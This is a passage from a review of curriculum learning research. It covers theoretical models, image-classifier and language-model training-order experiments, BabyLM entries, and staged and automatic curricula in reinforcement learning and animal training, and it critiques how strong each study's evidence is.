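$$K \times 2^{T-2} + P^{\,2-T}$$

where $P$ is the agent's chance of making a single choice correctly when it begins the whole task. For an agent that trains on the whole task from the start, with two components, the time is roughly proportional to

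$$\frac{2^{T-2}}{a_1^2 + a_2^2}$$

where $a_1$ is the attention the agent initially gives the first component multiplied by the attention it ought to give it, and $a_2$ is the same for the second component.

Suppose each episode has eight choices. The correct weights are 0.97 for the first component and 0.26 for the second, but the agent starts with them swapped. Both $a_1$ and $a_2$ are then about 0.25, and direct training takes 64 / 0.125 = 512 units of time. With the curriculum, learning the two components takes 2 × 64 = 128 units. The agent then has about a two-in-three chance of getting each choice right, and learning to combine the components takes only about 11 more units, for a total of 139, a little over a quarter of the time direct training takes.

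If the agent starts with the correct weights, however, the same formulas give about 73 units for direct training and 129 for the curriculum. These figures are rough because the formulas are approximations, but they suggest that learning the parts first isn't always worthwhile. It helps most when the agent begins by attending to the wrong things and when episodes are long.

Without noise, both agents eventually learn the task, but the one with the curriculum learns it faster. When Lee and colleagues added moderate noise to the updates of the attention weights, the agent with the curriculum learned the whole task and the other failed. The curriculum helps because the agent can learn the component skills before it has to cope with errors in how it combines them.

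The model assumes that the components are unrelated, that the right answer is a weighted sum of their outputs, and that the agent can earn a reward for practising each component alone. Many reinforcement learning curricula make rewards less sparse by shortening the task. In this model, each component has as many choices per episode as the whole task, and the curriculum instead provides a different source of reward. The comparison does not include an agent that practises the components and the whole task in random order.

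A supervised experiment in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) suggests that mixing easy and hard tasks can help networks learn the hard ones, without a planned order. Throughout training, the researchers gave networks four small parity tasks, each with its own four inputs, and a large one, the product of all 16 inputs. Without the small tasks, networks took much longer to learn the large one. One explanation is that the first hidden layer computes the four small products and the second only has to multiply them.

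Theorists have also begun to analyse transformers, the type of network behind large language models. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) reviews one such result, in which a transformer efficiently learned to apply several operations in a row when training was staged across both the data and the layers.

### Curricula as paths between mixtures

Most of these results compare two or three fixed schedules, but Shin and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Curriculum Learning as Transport*, describe a curriculum as a path from a mixture of mostly easy examples to one of mostly hard examples. They measure the distance between two mixtures with the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one pile of sand into another, counting how much sand moves and how far. If training starts with every example at level 1 and ends with every example at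 level 3, the halfway point on the shortest path has every example at level 2. An equal blend of the two mixtures would instead have half of the examples at level 1 and half at level 3.

This framework separates factors that usually change together, such as the order, the total exposure to each level and the pace, but it does not predict whether a curriculum will help. Shin and Alvarez-Melis applied it to 12 artificial tasks, such as reversing a sequence or completing a string of brackets. They made each task harder in various ways, which gave 33 test conditions, and trained mostly small transformers from scratch with three different amounts of training. The table gives the models' average accuracy.

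| Amount of training | All levels, uniform sampling | All levels, shortest path | Hardest level, uniform sampling | Hardest level, shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.6% | 56.6% | 39.9% | 46.3% |
| Medium | 79.2% | 79.7% | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| Large | 92.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% | 89.7% |

The curriculum hardly changed overall accuracy but raised accuracy on the hardest level by four to six points. Part of the gain on hard problems came from sacrificing accuracy on easy ones, where uniform sampling did best.

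The researchers then held the total exposure to each level constant. Networks trained on the same mixture without progression did worse on hard problems than those trained with the curriculum. Training from hard to easy was usually even worse, and easy-to-hard training beat it on the hardest level in 92 of 99 comparisons. Order therefore had an effect beyond the choice of material. Pace also mattered, since curricula that went from almost all easy examples to almost all hard ones could fail badly if they moved too quickly or too slowly.

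These networks had mostly started with random weights. To test the effect of pretraining, Shin and Alvarez-Melis first trained a transformer on nine of the tasks together, then trained it a little further with or without a curriculum, removing any examples it had already seen. After a little pretraining, the easy-first path was 13.5 points more accurate than the reverse path and 3.9 points more accurate than training on the same mixture in constant proportions. After five times as much pretraining, those gaps shrank to 2.3 and 0.2 points.

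Part of the reason is that less remained to be learned. Under uniform sampling, accuracy on the hardest level rose from 84.7% to 93.7% as pretraining increased. In the bug-sorting experiment, earlier training on a one-feature rule had the opposite effect, but it had left learners with something to unlearn. Pretraining on the same family of tasks instead taught much of the required skill.

Shin and Alvarez-Melis gave three pretrained language models, with between one and three billion parameters, further training on science and reasoning questions. Uniform sampling had the highest average accuracy for every model and every amount of training, but it beat the better of two curricula by only 0.1 to 1.2 percentage points. Average scores ranged from 38% to 71%, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain these results. The questions were also harder to rank by difficulty than the artificial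 tasks, since school grade and question length are only rough guides to what a language model finds difficult.

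## Training-order experiments on image classifiers and language models

In supervised learning, every example comes with its answer, so a network can usually learn something from the first training step, even on hard examples. The same is true of language models during pretraining, where the answer is the next word of the text. A curriculum can therefore only help these networks make better use of a signal they already have, whereas it has to help a learner that would otherwise get no signal when rewards are sparse.

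### Starting small

Jeffrey Elman's 1993 experiment inspired much of this research. He trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language, some of which had relative clauses. In a sentence like "the girls who feed the cat walk", the network must remember the plural "girls" across the clause to predict "walk" and not "walks". The network failed when Elman trained it on the full mixture of simple and complex sentences from the start, but succeeded when he began with simple sentences and gradually raised the share of complex ones. It also succeeded on the full mixture when he cleared its memory every few words at first and later let it remember longer stretches. He suggested that children's limited memory might likewise help them learn a language.

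Douglas Rohde and David Plaut repeated this kind of experiment in 1999 and found that similar networks could learn from the full mixture right away. They then made the language more like English by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs. The more English-like it became, the more a simplified start held the networks back. Elman's curriculum had looked essential only because his own networks failed to learn from the full mixture.

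### Image classifiers

For *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020), Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur trained more than 25,000 image classifiers, enough to distinguish small gains from chance. They ranked photographs by how reliably networks classified each one after training on others. Two other measures gave much the same ranking: a trained network's loss on the photograph, and the point in training after which a network always classified it correctly.

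A schedule then set how many images the network could draw on at each point in training. It might start with the easiest 20% and reach the full set four-fifths of the way through. The researchers tried each of 180 schedules with images added from easy to hard, from hard to easy and in random order. The random order is a control because it also starts with a small pool of images. If it does as well as the easy-to-hard order, starting with easy images made no difference.

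With 100 passes through the data, none of the three orders beat uniform sampling by a statistically significant margin. Many schedules looked better than the average ordinary run, but the best of 180 schedules will usually show an apparent gain by chance. If all 180 were equally good, the best score would still be about 2.7 standard deviations above their average, or about half a percentage point when the standard deviation is 0.2 points. Wu and colleagues therefore did 540 ordinary training runs, divided them into 180 groups of three, and compared the best schedule with the best group.

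Curricula did help under two conditions, the first of which was very short training. Easy-first training beat uniform sampling with five passes through the data, and by a wider margin with a single pass. Hard-first training did not help. With a single pass, a curriculum that added examples in random order also beat uniform sampling, so some of the gain came from starting with a small pool of examples.

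In the other condition, the researchers scrambled the labels of 20% to 80% of the images, and easy-first training won by a wide margin at every level. But at 20% and 60%, the best schedules never introduced the mislabelled images, which count as "hard" because their labels make no sense. These schedules were effectively cleaning the data, which isn't a curriculum under the definition of Bengio and colleagues, in which every example has full weight by the end.

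The researchers found the same pattern on two larger collections of food photographs. They warn against extending their conclusions to very different tasks, and their classifiers are small by today's standards.

### From images to text

Language models usually train under conditions similar to the two in which curricula helped image classifiers, because they train on most of their text only once and much of it is messy. Wu and colleagues chose short training and wrong labels partly to imitate this. They also cite GPT-3 and T5, two early large language models, as evidence that curricula are standard practice for text. However, they describe the developers of these models drawing on some sources more heavily than others, which is not a curriculum unless the mixture changes during training.

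Later experiments on text support the prediction about speed. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 language models on up to 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Curricula sped up the early and middle parts of training, with 18% to 45% fewer steps. Speed alone matters less in image classification, where one can train for longer. Developers of language models usually stop when the budget runs out, even if the model is still improving, so faster learning can produce a better model.

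The gains are not dependable, though. In *Generative Curriculum Learning*, Maini (2026) implemented a representative set of existing curriculum methods and found that one improved results by 6 percentage points on one body of text and worsened them by 6 on another. Only uniform sampling was robust to the choice of text.

### Why the results conflict

"Curriculum" covers very different procedures. Toborek, Seiffarth and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Curriculum Learning in NLP*, compared 107 curriculum methods from 90 papers on language processing. To judge which examples are hard, researchers most often use signals from a model working on the task itself. Others use sentence length, readability, the loss of a separate model, or the time that human annotators needed. These measures differ in which examples they rate as hard, so success with one is weak evidence that another will work.

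The schedules differ as much as the measures. In a curriculum with three levels of difficulty, for example, one common schedule mixes all three levels in the third stage, while another uses only the hardest. Average difficulty rises at each stage in both, but the second schedule doesn't let the network rehearse the easy material, which risks catastrophic interference. Toborek and colleagues note that researchers seldom compare these two kinds of schedule.

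Curricula that measure difficulty by the model's current loss are even harder to interpret. Every example gets easier by this measure as the model improves, so researchers can't easily tell whether a change in average difficulty came from the schedule or from the model's progress. Other methods called curricula filter out unreliable or off-topic text, much like the schedules that skipped mislabelled images.

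Lowering the learning rate can also hide a curriculum's benefit. Developers commonly lower it during training, so the same gradient moves the weights less at the end than at the beginning. *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* applies this to curricula that sort text from low to high quality, which had brought only limited improvements in earlier studies. If the learning rate has fallen to a tenth of its peak by the time the best text arrives, each step on that text has a tenth of the influence it would have had at the peak. This agrees with Mignacco and Mori's calculations, in which the best order of difficulty depended on whether the learning rate could also change.

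### A comparison of two runs

Many reports of curricula in large models rest on very few runs because each run is expensive. In *ZGCM-1*, the ZGCM Team (2026) describes training an open language model with about seven billion weights at China's Zhongguancun Academy. The team cites Zhang and colleagues as a reason to try a curriculum, and for roughly the first trillion tokens of training, it sorted general text from simple to complex vocabulary.

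They did not sort code or mathematics this way, because the measure gave absurd results there. It ranked a program that builds a grid from tiles among the easiest 0.01% of code and a two-line snippet that loads a file among the hardest 0.01%. A difficult puzzle about connecting cells without crossing lines ranked 63rd easiest of 55,743 mathematical texts, while a one-line statement that $(a+b)+c = a+(b+c)$ was among the three hardest. The team instead shuffled the code and mathematics and mixed them in throughout training.

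Before the main run, they trained two models of the same size on 10 billion tokens each, one in random order and one with the curriculum. They scored both in bits per byte, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A score of 1 means that the model gives the correct next byte (roughly, the next character) a probability of one half, as a geometric mean, and a score of 2 means one quarter.

| Test material | Random order | Curriculum |
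|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.99 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| School science questions (ARC) | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 1.05 | 1.08 |

On code, the average probability the model gave to the correct byte rose from about 25% to 57%, which would be a huge effect for a change in training order. But the team did not test the two models on matched samples of code, and they treat the result only as evidence of the effect's direction. The mathematics comparison used matched samples and showed a small gain.

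Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. The curriculum model also trained without the documents that had the most extreme vocabulary scores, most of which were garbled, so its advantage could come from cleaner text. Oddly, the largest gain was on code, which the curriculum did not sort. One run per condition also can't show how much two identically trained models would differ by chance. Wu and colleagues needed hundreds of ordinary runs to establish that for small image classifiers. The three small losses on general benchmarks are not independent evidence, since they all come from the same pair of models.

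Two runs can justify further investigation, or a low-stakes choice by a team that has to pick some order anyway, but they are too few to estimate how much the curriculum helped. The trial covered only about 1% of the stage in which the team went on to use the curriculum, so it doesn't show whether the gains would last. In later training on examples of agents at work, the same team found that mixing them with general examples worked better than putting the general examples first.

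### Text written to be a curriculum

Maini argues that existing methods fail because they impose an order on text that nobody wrote to be taught in sequence. A web page on fractions may assume knowledge that appears only on harder pages in the collection, or on none of them, and sorting the pages can't supply the missing steps. Maini therefore chose the stages first and then generated text for each by rewriting mathematics problems for school grades 1 to 7.

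Models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion weights then trained on these problems, either in grade order or shuffled. Those trained in grade order scored 3 to 6 percentage points higher on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems. Maini reports that the advantage also held for code.

Both groups of models trained on the same rewritten problems, so the gain comes from the order of the problems, not the rewriting. Toborek and colleagues recommend this comparison. Without it, a researcher could mistake the benefit of clearer or more varied text for the benefit of ordering.

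The scores count a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts is right, which can make a modest improvement look larger. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight. If the chance per attempt rises to 11%, the chance of at least one success rises to 61%, and at 12% it reaches 64%. For problems like this one, a gain of 3 to 6 points means only one or two more successes per hundred attempts. The relation is different for problems that a model nearly always or almost never solves.

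Maini's result fits those of Shin and Alvarez-Melis, whose curricula helped with the hardest versions of artificial tasks but not with ordinary questions. In both studies, order mattered when the material had a real progression. This benefit is more limited than the popular claim implies, because almost none of the text available for pretraining was written as a course. Generating trillions of tokens of text with such a progression would be expensive, and that cost should be counted against whatever the curriculum saves.

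### Orders for BabyLM models

The BabyLM challenge, held annually since 2023, returns to Elman's question with modern networks. Entrants train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, amounts closer to what a child hears than the trillions in ordinary pretraining. The organisers test the models' grammar with pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

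Speech to children becomes more complex as they grow, and many entrants have tried to imitate that progression by ordering the text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary or how deeply the grammar nests. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that these hand-made orders have not consistently improved scores, whereas orders that depend on the state of the model have had a substantial effect. One such method ranks texts by how much they influence the model's predictions early in training. Two winning entries in 2025 built something similar into training. Their models learned by filling in hidden words, and the training focused less on words they could already guess as it went on.

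Children may still benefit from simple speech despite these results. Bazin and colleagues point out that the texts are only loosely child-like. In the winning entry of the second challenge, about 10% of the training data was speech addressed to children, and one winner in the third used none. Most models also go through their text three to ten times, while a child hears each sentence once. Pauses and gestures, such as a parent pointing at a dog, may make simple speech useful to a child in ways that a text file can't reproduce. The training orders that work for networks may also have no counterpart in human psychology.

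### Ordering by what the model is ready to learn

*What Should Data Teach?* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-controlled evidence for orders that depend on the model, focusing on one basic skill. If a text contains "dax 7" and later "dax" again, a model should be able to predict "7". To do this, it must link each token to the one before it, match the current token with its earlier occurrence, and carry over what followed. The researchers call the parts of the network that do this a circuit. It forms early in training, and the model can then use it on ordinary text.

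Researchers scored training examples by how strongly each one influenced the matching step of a circuit in a language model. Examples that were influential while the circuit was forming worked better than those that most influenced the finished circuit. This suggests that text that exercises a skill the model already has may not be the text that would have taught it that skill.

In tests with a small model of 160 million weights, Chen and colleagues varied only the order of the selected examples. Starting with examples that exercised the whole skill and then concentrating on matching led to better predictions overall than a mixed or reversed order. It also led to better predictions of mathematics and code than the mixed order, but did not help with web text.

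They then trained a model with about 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, starting with 1.2 billion selected tokens and sampling the rest in the ordinary way. A comparison model saw the same text in the usual order. The curriculum model matched the comparison model's final score after 82 billion tokens, so it needed about 18% less training to reach that score. It stayed ahead to the end, this time on every kind of text. The 18% doesn't account for the pilot run used to decide when to stop the selected material, or for the computation needed to score the examples.

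This is a gain in speed at a fixed budget, like those of Zhang and colleagues, and it came from a narrowly targeted opening phase rather than a long progression from easy to hard. Chen and colleagues argue that no single scale of difficulty is enough because what limits the model changes during training. Once their model could read an answer from its context, it still lacked facts that only its weights could supply. Later, it had the facts but sometimes failed to use them. In a separate experiment with a model of 350 million weights, they trained for each of these needs in turn, and the full sequence did better than versions that replaced one stage with control material. This shows that the stages contributed, but it does not show that their order was essential.

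### The order in which networks learn anyway

Wu and colleagues trained networks on images in random order, using 142 combinations of network design and training method, and recorded the point after which each network always classified a given image correctly. Similar networks learned the images in similar orders, which Wu and colleagues call an implicit curriculum. An easy-first schedule barely changed this order. A hard-first schedule led the network to learn difficult images sooner but didn't improve its final accuracy.

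The same may be true of language. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested what they call the implicit curriculum hypothesis, that skills appear during pretraining in a stable order, with simple skills before the combinations that depend on them. They used models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion weights, whose developers had published copies saved at intervals during training. They tested every copy on 91 short tasks and recorded when each model first reached 80% accuracy on each task.

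The models learned copying first, then simple changes such as putting a word in capitals, then changes of grammatical form, and then translation and other tasks that require knowledge. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders in which they learned the tasks averaged 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. Two models from the same developers, one trained mainly on ordinary language and the other with much more code, had a correlation of 0.87.

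This suggests why an imposed order so often adds little. If a network picks up simple patterns first whatever it sees, an easy-first curriculum mostly repeats what the network would have done anyway. People in the tilted-stripe experiment of Volk and colleagues also seem to have learned from easy to hard when the trials were shuffled. An imposed order could still speed up learning, because uniform sampling uses many early steps on material that the network can't yet learn from. That would explain why short training benefits most. In theoretical models, a large enough network has little else to gain from a curriculum.

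The explanation is an inference, however, since a consistent order may not be the best one. Part of the consistency may also come from Liu and colleagues' use of a fixed threshold for success. The orders agreed much less when they measured success as reaching a given fraction of each model's own best score. They consider the fixed threshold more meaningful because a weak model can reach most of its own best score without being able to do the task.

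Models also sometimes learned a combined task before its parts. In 54 of 76 cases, they mastered the combined task no earlier than its parts, as the hypothesis predicts. In 19 cases, they mastered it before one of the parts, and in three cases before both. All three involved naming the first letter of a word, which seems basic to people who learned to read by spelling. Language models receive text as tokens, which are often whole words, so they have no direct access to the letters inside a word. A curriculum based on human ideas of what is basic would probably introduce this skill at the wrong point.

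## Hand-designed curricula in reinforcement learning

An RL agent with a sparse reward may never get a useful signal during training, so staging can matter far more in RL than in supervised learning. For example, suppose a combination lock requires 20 choices in a row, each between two options, and the agent gets a reward only if the lock opens after the last choice. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), and a failed attempt doesn't show which choices were wrong. In supervised learning, a single labelled example would contain all 20 correct choices.

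Now suppose the agent starts with the first 19 choices already made correctly. It only has to get the last one right, which takes two attempts on average. The trainer then moves the start back one step. The agent must find choice 19 and then repeat choice 20, which it already knows, and this again takes about two attempts. After 20 stages and about 40 attempts in all, the agent can open the lock from the beginning. With $n$ choices of $K$ options each, random play needs about $K^n$ attempts and the backward curriculum about $n \times K$.

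This calculation assumes that the trainer can put the lock into any half-finished state, which is easy in a simulator but not always possible with a physical robot. It also assumes that the agent learns a choice from one success and never forgets it. A real agent would need many successes per step, and it might start to unlearn the later choices whenever an early mistake left them unrewarded, as the simulated students of Tong and colleagues did. But even if each stage took a thousand attempts instead of two, the total would be 20,000, far below a million.

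### Ways to stage a task

To set the lock's first 19 choices, the trainer has to know the combination, so there is little reason to train an agent. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa et al., 2017) describes a method that needs only one example of the finished state, such as a ring already on its peg. A program takes random actions from that state, and each state it reaches becomes a starting point for the agent. Once the agent can reach the goal from there, further random actions lead to starting points farther away. The method assumes that the agent can get from any of these states to any other. It would fail for frying an egg, since no action turns a fried egg back into a raw one.

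Random actions may miss the awkward positions that make a task hard, so *Adaptive Curriculum Generation from Demonstrations for Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Control* (2019) takes its starting points from a recorded demonstration, working backwards from the end. *Automated curriculum generation for Policy Gradients from Demonstrations* (2019) also takes its stages from demonstrations. In *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021) warn that a biased set of starting points can make the agent overfit to those positions or slow the move away from the goal. They trained several agents at once and periodically swapped their critics, which estimate how much reward to expect. This improved both performance and learning speed.

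Another approach is to start with a smaller version of the task. *Recurrent neural networks that learn multi-step visual routines with reinforcement learning* describes networks that had to follow a curve across a grid of pixels and pick out its end, a task that neuroscientists also teach to monkeys in stages. The networks began with single coloured pixels and moved on to curves of three pixels, which grew by one pixel each time the networks reached 85% accuracy. All 24 networks learned to trace nine-pixel curves, after 19,000 trials on average, while monkeys need tens of thousands. These figures don't show how much the stages helped.

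A designer can also teach the component skills first and then combine them. Narvekar and colleagues define a curriculum as a graph instead of a line because one task may build on several others, as a university course may have several prerequisites. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* trained networks to choose between offers. Networks that had first learned a standard choice task needed fewer trials to learn three harder ones, and networks that had also learned a task with risky offers needed fewer still. These counts exclude the trials spent on the earlier tasks.

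### The same stages for networks and people

Krueger and Dayan (2009), in *Flexible shaping*, studied a task that is hard because it requires memory at two time scales. A stream of numbers and letters appears one at a time, and the learner presses one of two keys after each. If the most recent number was a 1, the target is an X straight after an A. If it was a 2, the target is a Y straight after a B. In the stream 1, A, X, B, Y, 2, A, X, B, Y, the targets are the first X and the last Y.

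In *Sequential learning in the form of shaping*, Krueger (2011) describes training a recurrent network with memory blocks that can hold on to a symbol. The first four stages taught it to remember the latest number over stretches that grew to 60 symbols. Two more stages taught it to remember an A, and then a B, for one step, and the seventh was the full task. Networks trained only on the full task needed an average of 186 epochs of about 150 symbols each. Networks that went through the early stages first needed 39 epochs on the full task, plus the equivalent of 74 for the early stages, which is about 40% less training in total.

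The advantage of staging grew with the difficulty of the task. When Krueger allowed up to 40 pairs of letters between numbers instead of 4, networks without staging needed about 27 times as many symbols to learn the task. The staged networks also performed better on stretches longer than any they had trained on.

All of this depended on preventing the network from forgetting earlier skills. Whenever a new skill began, Krueger gave the network a fresh memory block and switched off the old ones, then turned them all on for the full task. When every block stayed active throughout, the staged networks needed 235 epochs on the full task alone, more than networks trained without stages. Krueger also showed that a network could usually detect the start of a new skill automatically, from a sudden rise in its errors.

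This network learned from correct answers rather than rewards, so it always had a signal to learn from. It had difficulty linking an answer to a number that had appeared several symbols earlier. Staging can therefore help with long delays as well as rare rewards.

Krueger then tried similar stages on people, with pictures in place of the letters and numbers. The 12 people who had staged training earned 76.5% of the available reward on the final test, against 51.5% for people who practised only the full task. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. The staged group also had more practice, because it spent about 11 epochs on the component tasks before starting the full one. People did not need anyone to partition their memory, although they knew when the task changed.

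### The rats' own curriculum

Hocker, Constantinople and Savin (2024), in *Composition of simple computational tasks captures the inductive biases of animals*, gave networks a task that Constantinople and other co-authors had earlier studied in rats. Each trial offers a reward of known size after an unknown delay, and the learner can wait or give up and start a new trial. One reward in five never arrives. The offers also come in blocks of about 40 trials, some rich and some poor, and nothing announces a new block. The best time to wait is

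$$t^* = \lambda\left(\log[R\,p] - \log[\bar{R}\,\lambda]\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the average delay (2.5 seconds), $R$ is the offer, $p$ is the chance that it arrives at all and $\bar{R}$ is the average reward in the current block. Doubling the offer makes it worth waiting 1.7 seconds longer. Doubling the average reward makes it worth waiting 1.7 seconds less, since the learner could be earning more elsewhere. Rats behave roughly this way. They wait longer for the same offer in a poor block than in a rich one.

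One group of networks trained on the full task directly. Another went through the rats' shaping stages, which began with trials where the reward always arrived and later added missing rewards and blocks. A third group did "kindergarten" exercises before the shaping stages, learning to remember a value, count time, add up inputs and infer which kind of block it was in.

Only the kindergarten group earned high rewards and waited as rats do. Networks trained on the rats' own curriculum either ignored the blocks or waited longer in high-reward ones, where rats wait less. Hocker and colleagues explain that a new network starts as a blank slate, unlike a rat. Exercises unrelated to the task didn't produce rat-like behaviour, so the content of the exercises mattered.

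The kindergarten group had other advantages, though: its exercises came with right answers, and it kept practising them during the final task, which protects against forgetting. The experiment therefore supports teaching relevant component skills, but not any particular order for them. Hocker and colleagues published a fuller study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. In the abstract, reproduced by Neuroscience News, they call the method compositional pretraining and again report that it makes training more efficient and brings networks closer to animal behaviour.

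### Order or variety

Most of these experiments compare a curriculum with training on the target task alone, so the gain could come from the variety of the tasks rather than their order. Liu and David (2026), in *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments*, tried to separate the two. Their agent drives a fire engine across a map of 64 squares. It earns 10 points for reaching the far corner and 1 for finding water. If it enters a burning square, it loses a point and the episode ends. The agent uses a table of how good each move is from each square, not a neural network.

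A program created easier maps by changing squares of the target map, for example by turning burning squares into road. It rated a map's difficulty by the share of direct routes that fire blocks. If fire blocks 14 of the 20 direct routes on a 16-square map, the difficulty is 0.7. The program then searched for a set of six maps, including the target, with difficulties spread as evenly as possible.

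Liu and David compared this sequence with 30 sequences of six randomly generated maps. They also sorted the same 30 sequences from easy to hard. The table shows how often trained agents reached the goal on the target map.

| Training steps per map | Target map only | Random maps | Random maps, easy to hard | Generated sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0% | 10% | 13% | 100% |
| 50,000 | 0% | 47% | 43% | 100% |
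| 100,000 | 0% | 63% | 63% | 100% |

Variety alone clearly helped, since the random sequences beat direct training at every budget. Sorting them by difficulty made no real difference, because with 30 sequences a gap of three percentage points is a single agent. The generated sequence did best because of either the maps it contained or how evenly their difficulty was spaced, but Liu and David never tested those maps in a shuffled order.

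The generated sequence's 100% is also less impressive than it looks beside the 63% for random sequences. The percentages for random maps match whole numbers of sequences, such as 19 out of 30 for 63%, which suggests that each agent either always reached the goal or never did. At the largest budget, about two in three random sequences apparently worked as well as the generated one. Liu and David also don't make clear whether every random sequence included the target map. If some didn't, their agents were tested on a map they had never practised on, which would make the generated sequence look better by comparison.

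Gaps between stages mattered in a further test. Agents that trained on at least the last three of the six maps in the generated sequence reached the goal every time, while an agent that trained only on the two hardest never did. Agents also took longer to adapt to a change of map when there were fewer maps in between.

### Curricula that non-experts design

Ordinary people are fairly good at choosing lessons for an agent. In *Curriculum Design for Machine Learners in Sequential Decision Tasks*, Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) asked 80 online workers to prepare a virtual dog for the command "move the bag to the yellow room". The workers could choose from 16 house layouts, each with its own commands. The layouts ranged from one with a single possible task to one with five rooms and three movable objects. An automated trainer then rewarded or punished the dog during the lessons, and Peng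 and colleagues counted how much feedback it needed.

The researchers had first tested 800 random curricula of one to four lessons. These reduced the feedback the dog needed on the target task, and longer ones reduced it more. When the total included feedback given during the lessons, random curricula did not reduce it for the easier of two target houses. For the harder house, they reduced the total when the trainer never made mistakes, but almost none did when the trainer was wrong 20% of the time.

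The workers designed lessons for the harder house. Their curricula prepared the dog better than random ones, so it needed less feedback on the target task. But it needed more feedback in total than with random curricula, though less than when trained from scratch by a trainer that was always right. To keep total feedback low, picking a few lessons at random would have been better.

Workers preferred to start with the simplest houses and to include houses that resembled the target. Half of them saw the 16 layouts arranged from simple to complex, and their most common step from one lesson to the next was to add rooms without adding objects, which was also among the best strategies in the simulations. The other half saw the layouts from complex to simple, and their most common step added neither rooms nor objects. The two groups' curricula worked about equally well. Workers could watch the dog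 train but received no scores for their curricula.

This dog never faced a sparse reward. The trainer responded to about half of its actions, and the dog already knew how to plan a route once it understood the command. Peng and colleagues deliberately chose target tasks that the dog could learn directly. Their results are therefore about how much effort a curriculum saves the teacher. The benefit might be larger for an agent that could not start learning without one.

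### Where staged training goes wrong

Stages that suit one learner may not suit another. Rane (2020), in *Learning with curricula for sparse-reward tasks in deep reinforcement learning*, trained artificial agents with a curriculum that people had developed to coax apes into learning tasks. The curriculum improved the agents' performance, particularly when rewards were sparse, but Rane also reports where curricula fell short.

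An agent can do very well on an easy stage without learning anything that carries over to later ones. In the fire-engine experiment, agents that trained on only one of the easier maps usually collected plenty of reward there, but none reached the goal on the target map. Narvekar and colleagues point out that many methods for transferring a skill between tasks assume that both tasks have the same states and actions. If the agent's actions change between stages, someone has to work out how the old actions correspond to the new ones.

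Designers also misjudge what is easy. One map had a moderate difficulty of 0.48 on Liu and David's measure because fire blocked only about half of its direct routes. But an agent trained only on that map never earned a positive total reward, and an agent whose curriculum began with it progressed slowly at first. A designer who relies on such a measure may put a hard stage too early.

An easy stage can teach a habit that later blocks a better strategy. In *Structured experience shapes strategy learning and neural dynamics*, Bowler, Azhar and colleagues (2025) trained mice and neural networks to compare the lengths of two puffs of the same odour, each lasting either 2 or 5 seconds. A mouse got water if it licked after the second puff when the lengths differed, but it had to hold back when both puffs lasted 2 seconds.

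The usual shaping for this task leaves out the short-short trials at first, so a mouse practises both short-long and long-short. Bowler and colleagues trained other mice on short-long trials alone, where they could succeed by licking after any long puff. In the full task, half of the trials are short-short, and the rest are split between short-long and long-short. Licking after any long puff therefore works on about 75% of trials and fails only on long-short, where the mouse licks too early. The mice were still doing this after eight days on the full task, by which time most mice given the usual shaping have mastered it.

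The networks had produced the same result before anyone tested the mice. Those given the usual shaping solved the task without errors, while those that began with short-long trials did no better than networks without shaping. All the networks had the same amount of training, and their performance had largely stopped improving, so good shaping improved final skill, not just learning speed. But the networks were trained on correct answers, and an agent that learns from rewards might find it even harder to drop a habit that is rewarded three times in four.

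Short-long trials are part of the full task, so this failure is hard to foresee. It happens because the learner can get those trials right with a shortcut. A designer can check for this by asking what the simplest successful strategy would be at each stage, and whether it would still be worth keeping at the next.

The timing of each new stage matters as well. If the agent with the combination lock correctly repeats each learned choice only 95% of the time, then in the last stage it has to get 19 choices right in a row and also find the new one, and the whole curriculum takes about 68 attempts instead of 40. At 80% reliability, it takes nearly 700. Waiting for perfection also adds attempts, since 20 extra practice attempts per stage would add 400 in total.

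The best time to move an agent to the next level depends on how quickly it learns and forgets, which a designer can't know in advance. Tong and colleagues' teaching rule addresses this by going back a level when progress stalls. They also used it to train deep RL agents on navigation tasks, where it did better than the other curricula they tried.

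## Automatic curricula in reinforcement learning, compared with random task selection

The teaching rule of Tong and colleagues decides when to move an agent up or down a level, but a person still has to put the levels in order. Automatic curricula don't need a person to do this, because an algorithm picks each training task from a large set based on the agent's recent performance. Most of this research uses games and simulators that can generate an almost unlimited number of levels, each a particular maze, dungeon or stretch of ground.

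The simplest alternative is to draw levels at random from the whole space throughout training. RL researchers call this version of uniform sampling domain randomisation. It needs no scores or record of past levels, and it is a respectable training method in its own right. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) cites strong results with it in robotics and in the magnetic control of plasma in fusion reactors. Most hand-designed curricula have been compared with training on the target task alone. Domain randomisation is a stricter comparison because it also gives the agent varied levels.

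### Learning progress

One family of methods chooses tasks more often when the agent's performance on them is changing. *Syllabus* (Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues, 2024), which presents a software library of curriculum methods, describes a version that other researchers developed to train agents in Minecraft. This version keeps two running averages of the agent's success rate on each task, one that responds quickly to recent results and one that responds slowly. Learning progress is the absolute difference between the two, before some rescaling. The figures below are invented to show how this measure behaves.

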